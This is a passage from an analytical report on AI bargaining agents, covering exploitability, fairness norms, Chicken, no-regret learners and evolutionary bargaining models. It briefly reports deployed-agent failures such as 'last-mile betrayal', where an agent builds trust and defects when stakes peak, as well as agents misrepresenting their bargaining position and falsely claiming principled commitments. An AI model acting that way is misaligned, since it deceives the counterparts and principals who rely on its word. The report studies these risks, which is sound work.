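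A fourth meaning concerns what a policy encourages other people to build. Yudkowsky thinks an agent should refuse (9, 14) because agents that can read its code would otherwise offer it nothing else. Even accepting (11, 13) from an agent that sincerely considers it fair would give others a reason to skew their definitions of fairness. (Yudkowsky would accept unfair terms only if the other side also did worse than at the fair point.)

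*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses this incentive for people who use learning agents. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the price is 1 minus total output. Each firm reports its costs to its own agent, which then learns how much to produce. If both firms report honestly, each earns 1/36. If firm 1 instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces too much, firm 2's agent learns to cut back, and firm 1 earns 1/32. The same model implies that firm 2's profit falls to 1/64. If both firms misreport strategically, they settle on reported costs of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each.

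Neither agent in this example has a fairness norm, but the firms have the same incentive as the designer of a bargaining agent to make their own agent more aggressive, because the other agent adapts. This incentive is not always harmful. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, misreporting leaves both users better off than honesty would.

### Concessions and gifts

The four meanings classify the same policies differently. In the table, player 1's principal considers the coin's payoffs of (3, 1.5) fair. An agent that always chooses Stravinsky represents voluntary generosity, for example because player 1's principal wants player 2 to have the better evening.

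| Meaning of exploitability | Player 1 always chooses Bach | Player 1 adapts | Player 1 always chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against a best-responder, compared with the limit of 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change in a flexible player 2's payoff if it starts insisting on Stravinsky | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Does player 1 end below its fair point, and player 2 above its own share there, if player 2 insists on Stravinsky? | no, both get 0 | yes | yes |
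| Does player 2's designer have a reason to train a harder agent? | no | yes | no |

The generous agent is as exploitable as the adaptive one by the first and third measures, but it isn't exploitable by the other two, because player 2 gets 2 whether it insists or not. An unconditional gift leaves the giver with less but doesn't reward anyone for demanding it. The adaptive agent gives more to counterparts that refuse to compromise than to those that compromise, so its flexibility can make other people's agents less flexible.

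None of the entries depends on why player 2 insists. A sincere egalitarian and a strategic demander, which adopted the egalitarian norm to raise its own payoff, get the same concession and reduce player 1's payoff by the same amount. But holding out against the sincere egalitarian wastes a deal that both sides wanted to make fairly, while the strategic demander may give in, since it has no attachment to the norm and would rather have 1 than 0.

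### Whether behaviour can reveal the motive

In player 2's position, the sincere egalitarian and a strategic demander that never backs down both choose Stravinsky in every round, so an observer cannot tell which is which from any record of the game. Stastny and colleagues' norm-adaptive algorithm, which tolerates any norm on its list, treats them alike.

The egalitarian and the strategic demander would choose differently in player 1's position. The egalitarian would still choose Stravinsky, for a payoff of 2, while the strategic demander would switch to utilitarianism and choose Bach, for a payoff of 4. Following a norm when it lowers an agent's own payoff is therefore evidence of sincerity. But agents that meet only once have no record of such choices, and a company that only sells may never be in the other position. A company that both buys and sells can train a separate agent for each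 role.

A strategic demander can also make the sacrifices needed to appear sincere while the stakes are low. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "last-mile betrayal" among the ways deployed agents can fail, in which an agent builds trust over repeated dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. The same list includes agents that misrepresent their bargaining position and agents that find a flaw in a counterpart and build a strategy around it. Economists' reputation models start from the observation that a demander can profit from being mistaken for a sincere one.

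Records of outcomes alone are even weaker evidence of exploitation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that used Bayesian statistics in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents pushed for as much as they could get and often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Total gains could look similar despite these differences, so the pattern of offers and rejections is better evidence than the final deal, though a strategic demander can imitate that pattern too.

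Inspecting the agent may not settle the question either. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, firm 1's agent sincerely pursues the goal it was given, and the manipulation happened earlier, when the firm entered a false cost. A company could likewise choose the most profitable of several fairness norms and train an agent to follow it sincerely.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) describes "unforgiving" agents, which would rather punish a counterpart forever than accept any settlement except the one they prefer. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they behave as if each had committed to a demand, although neither chose to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that language-model agents make value-based commitments to one another, and lists as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming principled commitments.

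An agent can respond only to what it observes, so unless it has evidence from outside the negotiation, conceding to sincere egalitarians means conceding to anyone who acts like one. Player 1's principal therefore has to choose a single policy for sincere egalitarians and strategic demanders, based on how common each is and how many more strategic demanders the policy will attract.

### Insisting or adapting is a game of Chicken

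Suppose each principal chooses between two agents before the concerts begin. An insisting agent always chooses its principal's favourite concert, and an adaptive one accepts either concert and picks again at random after a mismatch. The payoffs below ignore the round or so that the agents lose before they settle on the same concert.

| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 adapts |
|---|---|---|
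| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 adapts** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each player does best by insisting while the other adapts, next best if both adapt, worse if only the other insists, and worst if both insist. Each player's best reply is therefore to do the opposite of what the other does. This gives the game two equilibria in which one side insists and the other adapts, and each principal prefers the one in which its own side insists.

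In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random, each insisting with probability 1/3. The numbers here are an original calculation from the payoffs above. If player 2 insists with probability q, player 1 expects 4(1 − q) from insisting and 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q from adapting, which are equal when q = 1/3. If player 1 insists with probability p, player 2 expects 2(1 − p) from insisting and p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 0.5p from adapting, which are equal when p = 1/3. One time in nine, both insist and the deal breaks down. The expected payoffs are about 2.67 for player 1 and 1.33 for player 2, less than the 3 and 1.5 their principals would get if both adapted.

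Breakdown can happen more often than one time in nine, because that figure depends on each side knowing how likely the other is to insist. If both principals believe there is a one in four chance that the other will insist, insisting looks better to both (3 against 2.75 for player 1, and 1.5 against 1.375 for player 2), so both insist and breakdown is certain. Clifton gives this situation, in which each player rationally expects the other to swerve, as an example of how capable agents can end up in a conflict that neither wants.

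An agent that waits to see what the other side does gives the other side the advantage. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls an idea from his early work, that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". DiGiovanni applies similar reasoning to AI systems in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). An agent that makes its demand depend on its counterpart's gives up the chance to influence what the counterpart demands. If both agents avoid this by committing without looking at each other's demands, they are back to choosing simultaneously in Chicken.

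Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, found the same structure among learning agents. In their version of Chicken, each player got 3 if both gave way and 1 if neither did. If only one gave way, that player got 1.5 and the other got 3.5. A strategy called Bully, which never gives way, averaged about 3.37 against simple learners that adjusted to their opponent's play. Pairs of these learners averaged between 2.4 and 2.9, but two Bullies would get only 1 each. Littman and Stone wrote that Chicken has an "incentive to act stupid", and that two smart players will each delay learning for as long as possible, hoping the other learns first.

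*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024, to play repeated Chicken. Two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 each, because in each training run one player came to give way to the other, and neither side was consistently favoured. The paper then replaced one learner with a "shaper", trained across several of its opponent's learning updates so that it could learn to influence them. The shaper cut its rate of swerving early in training and averaged 2.98, while its opponent averaged 1.01. The opponent's initial rate of swerving made little difference, because the shaper got nearly everything from all of them. Opponents that started out swerving about three quarters of the time ended with 1.00, and those that started at one quarter ended with 1.05. In a game where both players preferred the same outcome,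 a shaper raised both averages from 1.30 to 3.96, so the ability to influence an adaptive partner does harm only where interests conflict.

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) reports that learners which succeed by steering others can behave "arrogantly" in Chicken, with catastrophic results against copies of themselves. It adds that a malicious opponent could wreck such a learner's performance just by using the same algorithm.

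People seem to insist less than they should in theory. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let laboratory subjects commit in advance to rejecting some of the offers they might receive. In theory, this gives them the same power as someone making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Subjects used the commitments to get better terms, but they demanded less than people who actually made such offers.

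### How the weights on norms move an agent along the trade-off

An agent that favours its preferred norms when it redraws will have more trouble reaching agreement with counterparts that prefer other norms. The figures below, again an original calculation, show how much more trouble it has in the concert game.

Suppose that in each round until the players match, player 1's agent draws Bach with probability a and player 2's agent draws Bach with probability b. They match in each round with probability m = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). On average, they miss (1 − m)/m concerts before matching, and they settle on Bach with probability ab/m.

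| Player 1's weight on Bach | Player 1's average payoff per concert after settling with an even-handed counterpart (b = 1/2) | Concerts missed on average against a counterpart that insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 1 (insists) | 4 | never match |

Player 1 misses one concert on average against the even-handed counterpart, whatever its weight, so it can lean towards Bach and get better terms without missing more concerts. It misses more only when it meets an agent that leans the other way. An agent that always tries to accommodate its counterpart is near the top of the table because it almost never misses a concert with someone who wants Stravinsky, though it almost never hears Bach.

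If both agents lean towards their own favourites with a weight of 0.9, they hear each concert equally often, as even-handed agents do, but they first miss about 4.6 concerts instead of 1. The next table gives average payoffs when each concert counts 4% less than the one before, as in most of Stastny and colleagues' experiments.

| | Player 2 even-handed | Player 2 leans to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
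| **Player 1 even-handed** | 2.88, 1.44 | 2.12, 1.83 |
| **Player 1 leans to Bach** | 3.65, 1.06 | 2.54, 1.27 |

With only these two settings available, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each principal does better if its agent leans, whatever the other's agent does, but both do worse when both agents lean than when neither does. Allowing outright insistence as well turns the game back into Chicken. Against an agent that leans to Stravinsky, player 1 would do even better by never drawing Stravinsky, averaging 2.94. But if player 2 reasons the same way, the two never attend a concert together.

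## The argument that robustness and safety from exploitation conflict

In the concert game, Player 1's agent can hold out for Bach or give way to an egalitarian counterpart, but no weighting of the two norms made it good at both. Stastny and colleagues argue that this conflict is general. They first derive a limit on how well two players can do when they follow different norms, then argue that a policy that exceeds this limit gives some counterpart a reason to change its norm.

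### How well players can do with different norms

Let M and N be two norms in a bargaining problem. The players' policies are m₁ and m₂ when both follow M, and n₁ and n₂ when both follow N. Each pair is an efficient Nash equilibrium, and the players disagree about which is better. Suppose player 1 follows M while player 2 follows N. The bound that Stastny and colleagues derive is that each player i gets at most the smaller of its two equilibrium payoffs:

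Vᵢ(m₁, n₂) ≤ min{Vᵢ(m₁, m₂), Vᵢ(n₁, n₂)}

The derivation uses each equilibrium once:

1. Because (n₁, n₂) is an equilibrium, player 1 cannot gain by replacing n₁ with m₁ while player 2 keeps playing n₂. So V₁(m₁, n₂) ≤ V₁(n₁, n₂).
2. Because (m₁, m₂) is an equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by replacing m₂ with n₂ while player 1 keeps playing m₁. So V₂(m₁, n₂) ≤ V₂(m₁, m₂).

Each player therefore gets at most what it would have got under the other player's norm. If each follows the norm it prefers, the other player's norm gives it less, so each gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two norms.

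The table applies this to three pairs of norms in the concert game.

| Player 1 follows | Player 2 follows | Upper bound | What fixed-norm agents get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | Stravinsky | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach | shared coin | 3, 1 | 2, 0.5 |
| shared coin | Stravinsky | 2, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Fixed-norm agents fall short of the bound in every row because neither agent responds to the mismatch. In the first row, the players could reach (2, 1) by hearing Bach a third of the time, hearing Stravinsky a third of the time, and going to different concerts otherwise. Stastny and colleagues suggest that if agents can settle on a joint policy, they may be able to reach the bound with any counterpart willing to do the same. Even at the bound, the players in the first row would waste a third of the concerts, and both would do better with the coin toss, which gives (3, 1.5).

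In some games the bound does no harm. In a zero-sum game, one player can fall below its limit only if the other rises above its own, so both get exactly what they would have got in either equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that strategies from different equilibria also combine to form an equilibrium in games between a defender who guards several targets and an attacker who picks one, although those games need not be zero-sum. Bargaining problems lack this property. When each player follows its preferred norm, the bound leaves each worse off than in its own favourite equilibrium and no better off than in the other.

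### When each side follows the norm that favours the other

The two equilibrium conditions give a weaker bound than the one above if the players follow each other's favourite norms. Each player still gets at most what it would have got under the norm the other follows, but that is now the larger of its two equilibrium payoffs.

A small counterexample constructed for this report shows that the stronger bound can fail. Two people reach a narrow doorway, and each chooses to wait or go.

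| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

"Player 2 goes first" and "player 1 goes first" are both equilibria, with payoffs of (1, 4) and (4, 1). If player 1 follows the first norm and player 2 the second, both wait and get 2, which exceeds the bound of 1 on each player's payoff. Stastny and colleagues assume that some other outcome is better for both players than the result of mixing norms. This holds in the example because tossing a shared coin to decide who goes first would give each player 2.5 on average.

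The doorway game is symmetric, but the argument is about asymmetric games. Changing the concert game avoids this problem. Suppose that when player 1 goes to Stravinsky and player 2 to Bach, they get (2.5, 1.2) instead of (0, 0), perhaps because each appreciates the other's gesture. Both concerts are still equilibria, the game is still asymmetric, and the coin's (3, 1.5) is still better for both than the mismatch. But the mismatch now gives both players more than the supposed limit of (2, 1).

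The asymmetric Coin Game may be a less artificial case. Fixed-norm agents did far better in it with one assignment of norms than with the other, although the normalised scores don't show whether either player exceeded its limit. The gap in the proof only slightly weakens the argument about exploitation, because a party that chooses a norm for profit will choose one that favours itself.

### Why a more robust policy gives counterparts a reason to switch

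Suppose player 1's agent has a flexible policy r, which chooses Bach with counterparts that follow the Bach norm and Stravinsky with counterparts that insist on it. A player 2 that follows the Bach norm could then gain by insisting on Stravinsky instead, so the two players' policies are not in equilibrium.

In general, if r does the same as m₁ with followers of M, it stays in equilibrium with them only if

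V₂(r, n₂) ≤ V₂(m₁, m₂)

This condition requires that player 2 get no more by following N than by following M. But player 2 prefers N, so any r that achieves N's full payoffs with followers of N breaks the condition. Stastny and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agents can send each other messages. Better communication can reduce misunderstanding, but player 2 still has a reason to ask for more.

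The conflict is a matter of degree. If player 1's principal will tolerate a gain of up to ε for a counterpart that switches, the right-hand side of the condition becomes V₂(m₁, m₂) + ε. In the concert game, player 2's limit rises from 1 to 1 + ε, and full agreement on Stravinsky requires ε = 1. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) takes the same approach to games in general and examines how much total welfare is achievable at each level of exploitability, meaning what players could gain by deviating. In one of its experiments, letting exploitability rise from 0 to 0.1 raised welfare from 0.4 to 1.0, so a small tolerance can greatly increase welfare in some games, though not in the concert game.

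Research on learning algorithms supports the second step without using norms or welfare functions. An agent's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have averaged with the best single action in hindsight, if its counterpart's actions had stayed the same:

regret = max over a of (1/T) Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here u is the agent's payoff, and aₜ and bₜ are what the agent and its counterpart did in round t. An agent that always chooses Bach against a counterpart that always chooses Stravinsky has a regret of 2, because it got nothing and could have had 2 per concert by choosing Stravinsky. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret shrinks towards zero against any counterpart. In player 1's position, it must eventually choose Stravinsky nearly always if its counterpart always does.

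*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that a player facing any no-regret learner can average as close to its Stackelberg value as it likes, given enough rounds. A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can get by committing first against a best-responder. The player uses a slightly altered version of its ideal commitment, chosen so that the reply it wants is the learner's best by a clear margin. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least that margin, so a no-regret learner can make such replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always equals or beats. In the concert game, player 2's Stackelberg value is 2, so it can lead every no-regret learner to Stravinsky.

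### Adapting to an insistent counterpart can itself be an equilibrium

According to Stastny and colleagues, a policy that is more robust than the bound allows "will cease to be in equilibrium". This is too strong if it means that the policy belongs to no equilibrium. For example, an agent for player 1 could start with Stravinsky and change concert after every mismatch. With a counterpart that always chooses Stravinsky, the pair gets (2, 2) every time. Player 1 has no better reply to a counterpart that never changes its choice, and player 2 is already getting the most it can, so the two policies are in equilibrium, as in the version of Chicken where one principal's agent insists and the other's adapts. The same agent also coordinates with a counterpart that always chooses Bach, missing only one concert before the pair gets (4, 1) every time.

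The argument does prove that a robust policy cannot be in equilibrium with every norm it accommodates. Against a given policy, player 2 does best by following the norm that gives it the highest payoff, so it has a reason to abandon any norm that gives it less. The agent in the example is in equilibrium with Stravinsky but not with Bach.

"Exploitable" must therefore mean exploitable relative to the norm that the counterpart abandons. The example agent is exploitable relative to Bach, because player 2 gains 1 by insisting on Stravinsky and player 1 loses 2, but it is not exploitable relative to Stravinsky. A utilitarian and an egalitarian can agree on every payoff in the game and still disagree about whether the agent has a flaw, because what counts as exploitation depends on which norm they consider fair.

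Economists who study learning algorithms use a different reference point. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) notes that any reasonable learner will eventually play its best reply to a fixed commitment, and reserves "manipulation" for gains beyond the Stackelberg value. By that standard, a learner that concedes to a counterpart insisting on Stravinsky is behaving normally.

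Deng and colleagues found three-action games in which a counterpart can get more than its Stackelberg value from learners that nearly always play whatever has done best so far, as many popular algorithms do. The counterpart can predict such a learner's moves from the learner's past payoffs, and can steer it by changing those payoffs. No-swap-regret algorithms ensure that the learner could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. Against them, and against any no-regret learner with only two actions, a counterpart's average payoff can't stay above its Stackelberg value. A designer can therefore remove this extra vulnerability without making the agent stubborn, but the original reason to insist on Stravinsky remains.

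### How grim punishment can leave both sides worse off

The bound is only an upper limit, and Proposition 1 of Stastny and colleagues describes how far below it players can fall. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff its counterpart can hold it to when the player makes its best reply:

minimax payoff of player i = min over the counterpart's actions of (max over i's own actions of i's payoff)

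In the concert game, player 2 can limit player 1 to a payoff of at most 2 by choosing Stravinsky, and player 1 can limit player 2 to at most 1 by choosing Bach. By randomizing between the two actions with the right probabilities, player 2 could lower player 1's maximum expected payoff to 4/3, and player 1 could lower player 2's to 2/3, but the proposition covers only punishments that repeat a single action.

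The proposition is about asymmetric bargaining problems in which the players repeat the same game. It assumes that each norm has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, and that each player's minimax payoff is below what its preferred norm gives it. Under these assumptions, there are policies that do everything their own norm asks but leave both players with no more than their minimax payoffs, from some round onwards, when the players' norms differ. The proof runs as follows:

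1. Each player complies with its norm until its counterpart makes a move that the norm does not prescribe. It then switches permanently to the action that holds the counterpart to its minimax payoff. When both players follow the same norm, nobody triggers the punishment, so these policies are still optimal for that norm.
2. When their norms differ, at least one player must eventually see a violation. Otherwise both would get what their preferred norms promise, which the bound rules out. That player starts punishing.
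3. The punished player now gets no more than its minimax payoff, which is less than its own norm promises. It must therefore see a violation too, and it starts punishing in turn.
4. Both players now punish each other forever. Each could get at least its minimax payoff by making its best reply, but it is using its moves to punish, so it may get less.

In the concert game, this punishment looks exactly like stubbornness, and the resulting payoffs of (0, 0) are well below the minimax payoffs of (2, 1).

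Proposition 1 shows only that such policies exist, and many policies for the same norms are more forgiving. But a developer could easily overlook the danger. A harsh punishment deters cheating and does no harm as long as everyone follows the same norm, so the developer would find no reason to soften it in tests against copies of the same agent.

Grim punishment also limits what a flexible agent can achieve, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example in which a player meets one of two partners without knowing which. With one partner, the player receives 2 per round as long as it always takes the first action. With the other, it must always take the second action to receive the same payoff. A single wrong choice reduces the payoff to 1 from then on. The player may make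 that mistake before it learns which partner it has, so the best it can do is guess, for an average of 1.5 per round. An agent that adapts after a mismatch therefore relies on its counterpart to forgive the mismatch.

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) proposes agents that do forgive. Each agent plays its part of an agreed convention and tracks its regret. If the regret passes a threshold, set high enough to allow for bad luck, the agent abandons the convention and switches to an ordinary learning algorithm. Replacing permanent punishment with learning makes the agent more robust when it meets strangers. It also makes the agent more exploitable than it was under the original convention, because a counterpart that commits to a strategy can obtain its own Stackelberg value against an agent that falls back on no-regret learning.

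### Which assumptions could be relaxed

The bound and Proposition 1 assume that both players know the whole game, including each other's payoffs. Without this knowledge, a strategic demander may not know what to demand. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a player who knows only that its counterpart is some kind of no-regret learner cannot reliably lead it to the Stackelberg outcome. But private payoffs would not protect player 1 much in the concert game, because player 2 can insist on Stravinsky successfully knowing only that player 1 would rather attend Stravinsky together than go to different concerts.

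*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies how a principal that doesn't know its counterparts' payoffs can commit its agent to the learning algorithm that does best on average against the counterparts it expects. Such a principal may tolerate some exploitation by rare strategic demanders in exchange for more deals with everyone else.

Private payoffs also make honest cooperation harder. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, consider a group of agents that learn rationally and cooperate well with one another, and show that these two facts are not enough for an outsider to cooperate with them. The group might open each game with a handshake, a sequence of moves that tells each agent what the other's payoffs are. With a possible actions, a handshake of k moves, and s different openings already observed, an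 outsider fails with probability

(1 − 1/aᵏ)(1 − s/a²ᵏ)

if all openings are equally likely. For two actions and five moves there are 1,024 possible openings. An outsider that has seen none of them fails 97% of the time, and one that has seen half still fails 48% of the time.

Loftin and colleagues propose that the outsider imitate a member of the group until it has learned its partner's payoffs, and then commit to a fixed strategy. The outsider chooses the strategy so that the partner's best reply gives the partner about as much as cooperation within the group would. They call this strategy "coercive", but it serves the partner's interests. A well-meaning stranger can thus lead a learner to a good outcome through the same responsiveness that lets a strategic demander exploit it.

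A second assumption is that each side's norm is fixed before play begins. If both agents instead hold the same higher-order norm, such as "let the coin decide after a mismatch", they are in a single equilibrium and the bound does not apply. But M and N can be higher-order norms too, so the bound still applies if the two sides hold different ones. Bringing the norms closer together helps, because the bound is then closer to what each side wanted. For example, player 2 can get at most 1 both with Bach against the coin and with Bach against Stravinsky, but it wants 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

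The problem is no easier when counterparts can adapt as they please. Loftin and Oliehoek also proved an impossibility result for partners that never hold a grudge, meaning that the long-run payoff from sticking to any one action is the same whatever happened before. Such a partner can take longer and longer to settle down, so the learner never finds out which action is best. In some games with at least three actions, every learning algorithm does worse against some partner of this kind than the best fixed action would. This is a worst case over all possible partners, including ones nobody would have a reason to build.

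The third assumption is that agents observe only each other's moves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when they would otherwise fail to coordinate. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that renegotiates, and both get at least the Pareto meet minimum, the pair of payoffs in which each party gets the least it would get in any efficient outcome. In the concert game this is (2, 1), which is also the upper bound for Bach against Stravinsky. At that point, if the other insists, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1 whether they insist or accept, so neither gains by insisting.

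## Why flexible bargainers attract greedy ones

An adaptive agent loses more to strategic demanders the more often it meets them, and flexible agents can make such demanders more common. Economists have studied this feedback in populations where successful strategies spread, and in pairs of bargainers who each try to convince the other that they never concede.

### Why a population needs agents that refuse

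*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models a population whose members meet in pairs to divide a pie. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone. Sophisticated agents recognise an opponent's strategy and adapt to it, taking whatever an obstinate opponent leaves and splitting the pie evenly with each other. If two demands add up to more than the pie, neither agent gets anything. Strategies that earn more become more common.

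An obstinate agent has a simple fixed-norm policy, while a sophisticated one resembles a norm-adaptive agent with every possible division on its list. The table shows the share of the pie that three kinds of agent get from each meeting.

| | Meets an agent that insists on half | Meets a flexible agent | Meets an agent that insists on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insists on half** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
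| **Flexible** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Insists on 90%** | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Demanding more than half the pie is unprofitable, however large the demand, only if flexible agents make up no more than half the population. This is because an agent that demands nearly the whole pie gets it from each flexible agent it meets, and nothing from those that insist on half. Suppose 60% of the population insists on half the pie and 40% is flexible. A newcomer that insists on 90% of the pie averages 0.36, less than the 0.5 that everyone else gets, so greed does not spread. If only 30% insist on half and 70% are flexible, the newcomer averages 0.63 and others start to copy it.

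This is why, in Ellingsen's stable states, more than half the population insists on exactly half the pie and everyone else is flexible, as *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) describes. These states are neutrally stable, meaning that a few newcomers with another strategy may do as well as the existing population but no better. Every meeting ends in an equal split, so an observer who saw only the deals could not tell how many agents would have accepted less.

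The agents that insist on half protect the flexible ones, but they get no reward for it. Against every opponent in the table, a flexible agent does at least as well as one that insists on half, and it does better against the greedy agent. Each developer therefore has a slight reason to make its own agent flexible. If enough developers do this, greed becomes profitable and all of them lose.

The losses can be large. A population with only the table's three strategies could also settle at 20% flexible agents and 80% that insist on 90% (calculated for this report from the table). Flexible and greedy agents would both average 0.18, and 64% of meetings would end without a deal. A few newcomers that insist on half could not restore the equal split, because they would average only 0.1.

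Ellingsen also finds that when the size of the pie is uncertain enough, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some meetings end in conflict. Uncertainty favours flexibility because two agents who each insist on 50 get nothing if the pie turns out to be 90, whereas a flexible agent would have taken the remaining 40. But "flexibility attracts greediness", as an earlier version of the paper puts it (Ellingsen, 1995), and the greedy agents exploit the flexible ones and clash with each other.

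Most negotiations that companies might hand to AI agents are closer to the noisy case, since the parties rarely know exactly what a deal is worth. Developers will therefore have good reasons to build flexible agents even if nobody cares about fairness.

### How simulated populations lose the equal split

Dawid and Dermietzel tested whether the equal split would last in a population with small random changes. They simulated 100 agents for 50,000 periods and paired them at random in each period. An obstinate agent could demand any share of the pie, from nothing to all of it, in steps of a tenth. Agents occasionally copied the strategies of others that had done well, and each copied strategy had a 1% chance of mutating into a random one.

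Dawid and Dermietzel first left out the flexible strategy. The population soon settled on demanding half and stayed there, apart from a few mutants. This happened under every copying rule they tried, even though the game without flexible agents has many other equilibria, such as some agents demanding 70% and others 30%.

Adding the flexible strategy made the equal split much less secure. In one typical run, it lasted until about period 23,000 and then collapsed for almost 10,000 periods. The collapse unfolded as follows:

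1. Nearly everyone insisted on half. A few agents mutated to the flexible strategy, which cost them nothing.
2. A few others mutated to demanding only 20%. Flexible agents took the remaining 80% from them and so did slightly better than agents that insisted on half. Chance also helped the flexible strategy to spread.
3. By this time many agents were flexible, although almost all deals were still equal splits.
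4. A few agents mutated to demanding the whole pie. They did so well against the flexible agents that others copied them, and both the flexible agents and those that insisted on half disappeared.
5. Almost everyone now demanded everything, so nearly every meeting failed and average payoffs fell close to zero.

Recovery took several attempts. Populations emerged in which some agents demanded more than half and others demanded the rest. Flexible agents did well in these populations and multiplied, which made demanding everything profitable again. The cycle ended only when one of the collapses happened to produce a population that insisted on half.

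The third step is the most worrying for anyone monitoring real negotiations, because the population had lost its protection against greed but the deals looked as fair as before. An observer could have noticed the change only by testing how agents responded to unfair demands.

How much damage the collapses did depended on how agents copied each other. In one set of simulations, all agents changed strategy at once every 50 periods, each copying the most successful of five randomly chosen agents. Demands differed from half by 0.22 of the pie on average, and the average payoff was 0.297. Since every deal gives the two sides 0.5 on average, about 41% of meetings must have failed. When agents could instead copy the most successful of all 100, the average deviation was 0.033 and the average payoff was 0.46, implying that about 8% of meetings failed. Collapses were more frequent in a run with this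 rule, but much shorter, because the whole population could switch to a better strategy at once.

Two other models give more stable results. Dawid and Dermietzel contrast their simulations with those of Carpenter (2002), who used 1,000 agents, no mutations and a rule that made each strategy's share proportional to its average payoff. Carpenter's populations did reach Ellingsen's stable states if they contained enough agents that insisted on half. In *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* (Khan, 2018), individuals respond to a random sample of past demands, and the only neutrally stable state is one where everyone demands half. A likely reason for the difference is that a single greedy newcomer would barely change the sample, so it could not count on its opponent to give way. Ellingsen's sophisticated agents, like norm-adaptive agents, adapt to their current opponent instead.

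The simulated flexible agents were also more compliant than a sensible norm-adaptive agent would be, since they accepted even a demand for the whole pie. Suppose flexible agents instead refuse any demand above a share c of the pie. An agent that insists on c then averages c times the fraction of the population that is flexible, which exceeds 0.5 only if that fraction is above 1/(2c). If the limit is 90%, greedy agents average more than half the pie once flexible agents exceed 56% of the population. If the limit is 60%, that threshold rises to 83%. A short list of norms that rules out extreme divisions therefore lets a population include many more flexible agents before greed spreads, but agents still have a reason to insist on the norm on the list that favors them most.

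### Why it pays to imitate a stubborn bargainer

Ellingsen's agents recognise each other's strategies, but real bargainers often have to guess, so a flexible party may gain by pretending to be obstinate. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses what happens when both parties can pretend.

Two parties divide a pie of size 1. Party i demands a share aᵢ, and the demands add up to more than the whole pie (a₁ + a₂ > 1). With probability zᵢ, party i is a stubborn type that never accepts less than aᵢ. Otherwise it is what Abreu and Gul call rational, meaning that it cares only about its own payoff and would give way if that gave it a higher payoff. Each party knows its own type, and both know the probabilities z₁ and z₂. A payoff of x at time t is worth xe^(−rᵢt) to party i, where rᵢ is its discount rate and a higher rate means less patience.

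A rational party makes the same demand as its stubborn type, because any other demand would reveal that it is rational. A party known to be rational soon accepts its opponent's demand if the opponent might still be stubborn. In effect, each party can either hold out or concede. This is a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and each hopes the other will concede first.

How fast does each party concede? Suppose party i has not yet conceded and will do so with probability λᵢdt in the next short interval dt. A rational party j can concede now and get 1 − aᵢ, or wait. Waiting costs it rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)dt through delay. If party i concedes in that interval, party j gets aⱼ instead of 1 − aᵢ, which is a gain of aᵢ + aⱼ − 1. In equilibrium, the expected gain must equal the cost:

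λᵢ(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1) = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1)

Party j would always wait if party i conceded faster than this, and would give up at once if party i conceded more slowly. The formula also implies that a greedier party concedes more slowly. Its opponent would get so little by giving in that it loses hardly anything by waiting, so a small chance of a concession is enough to keep it holding out.

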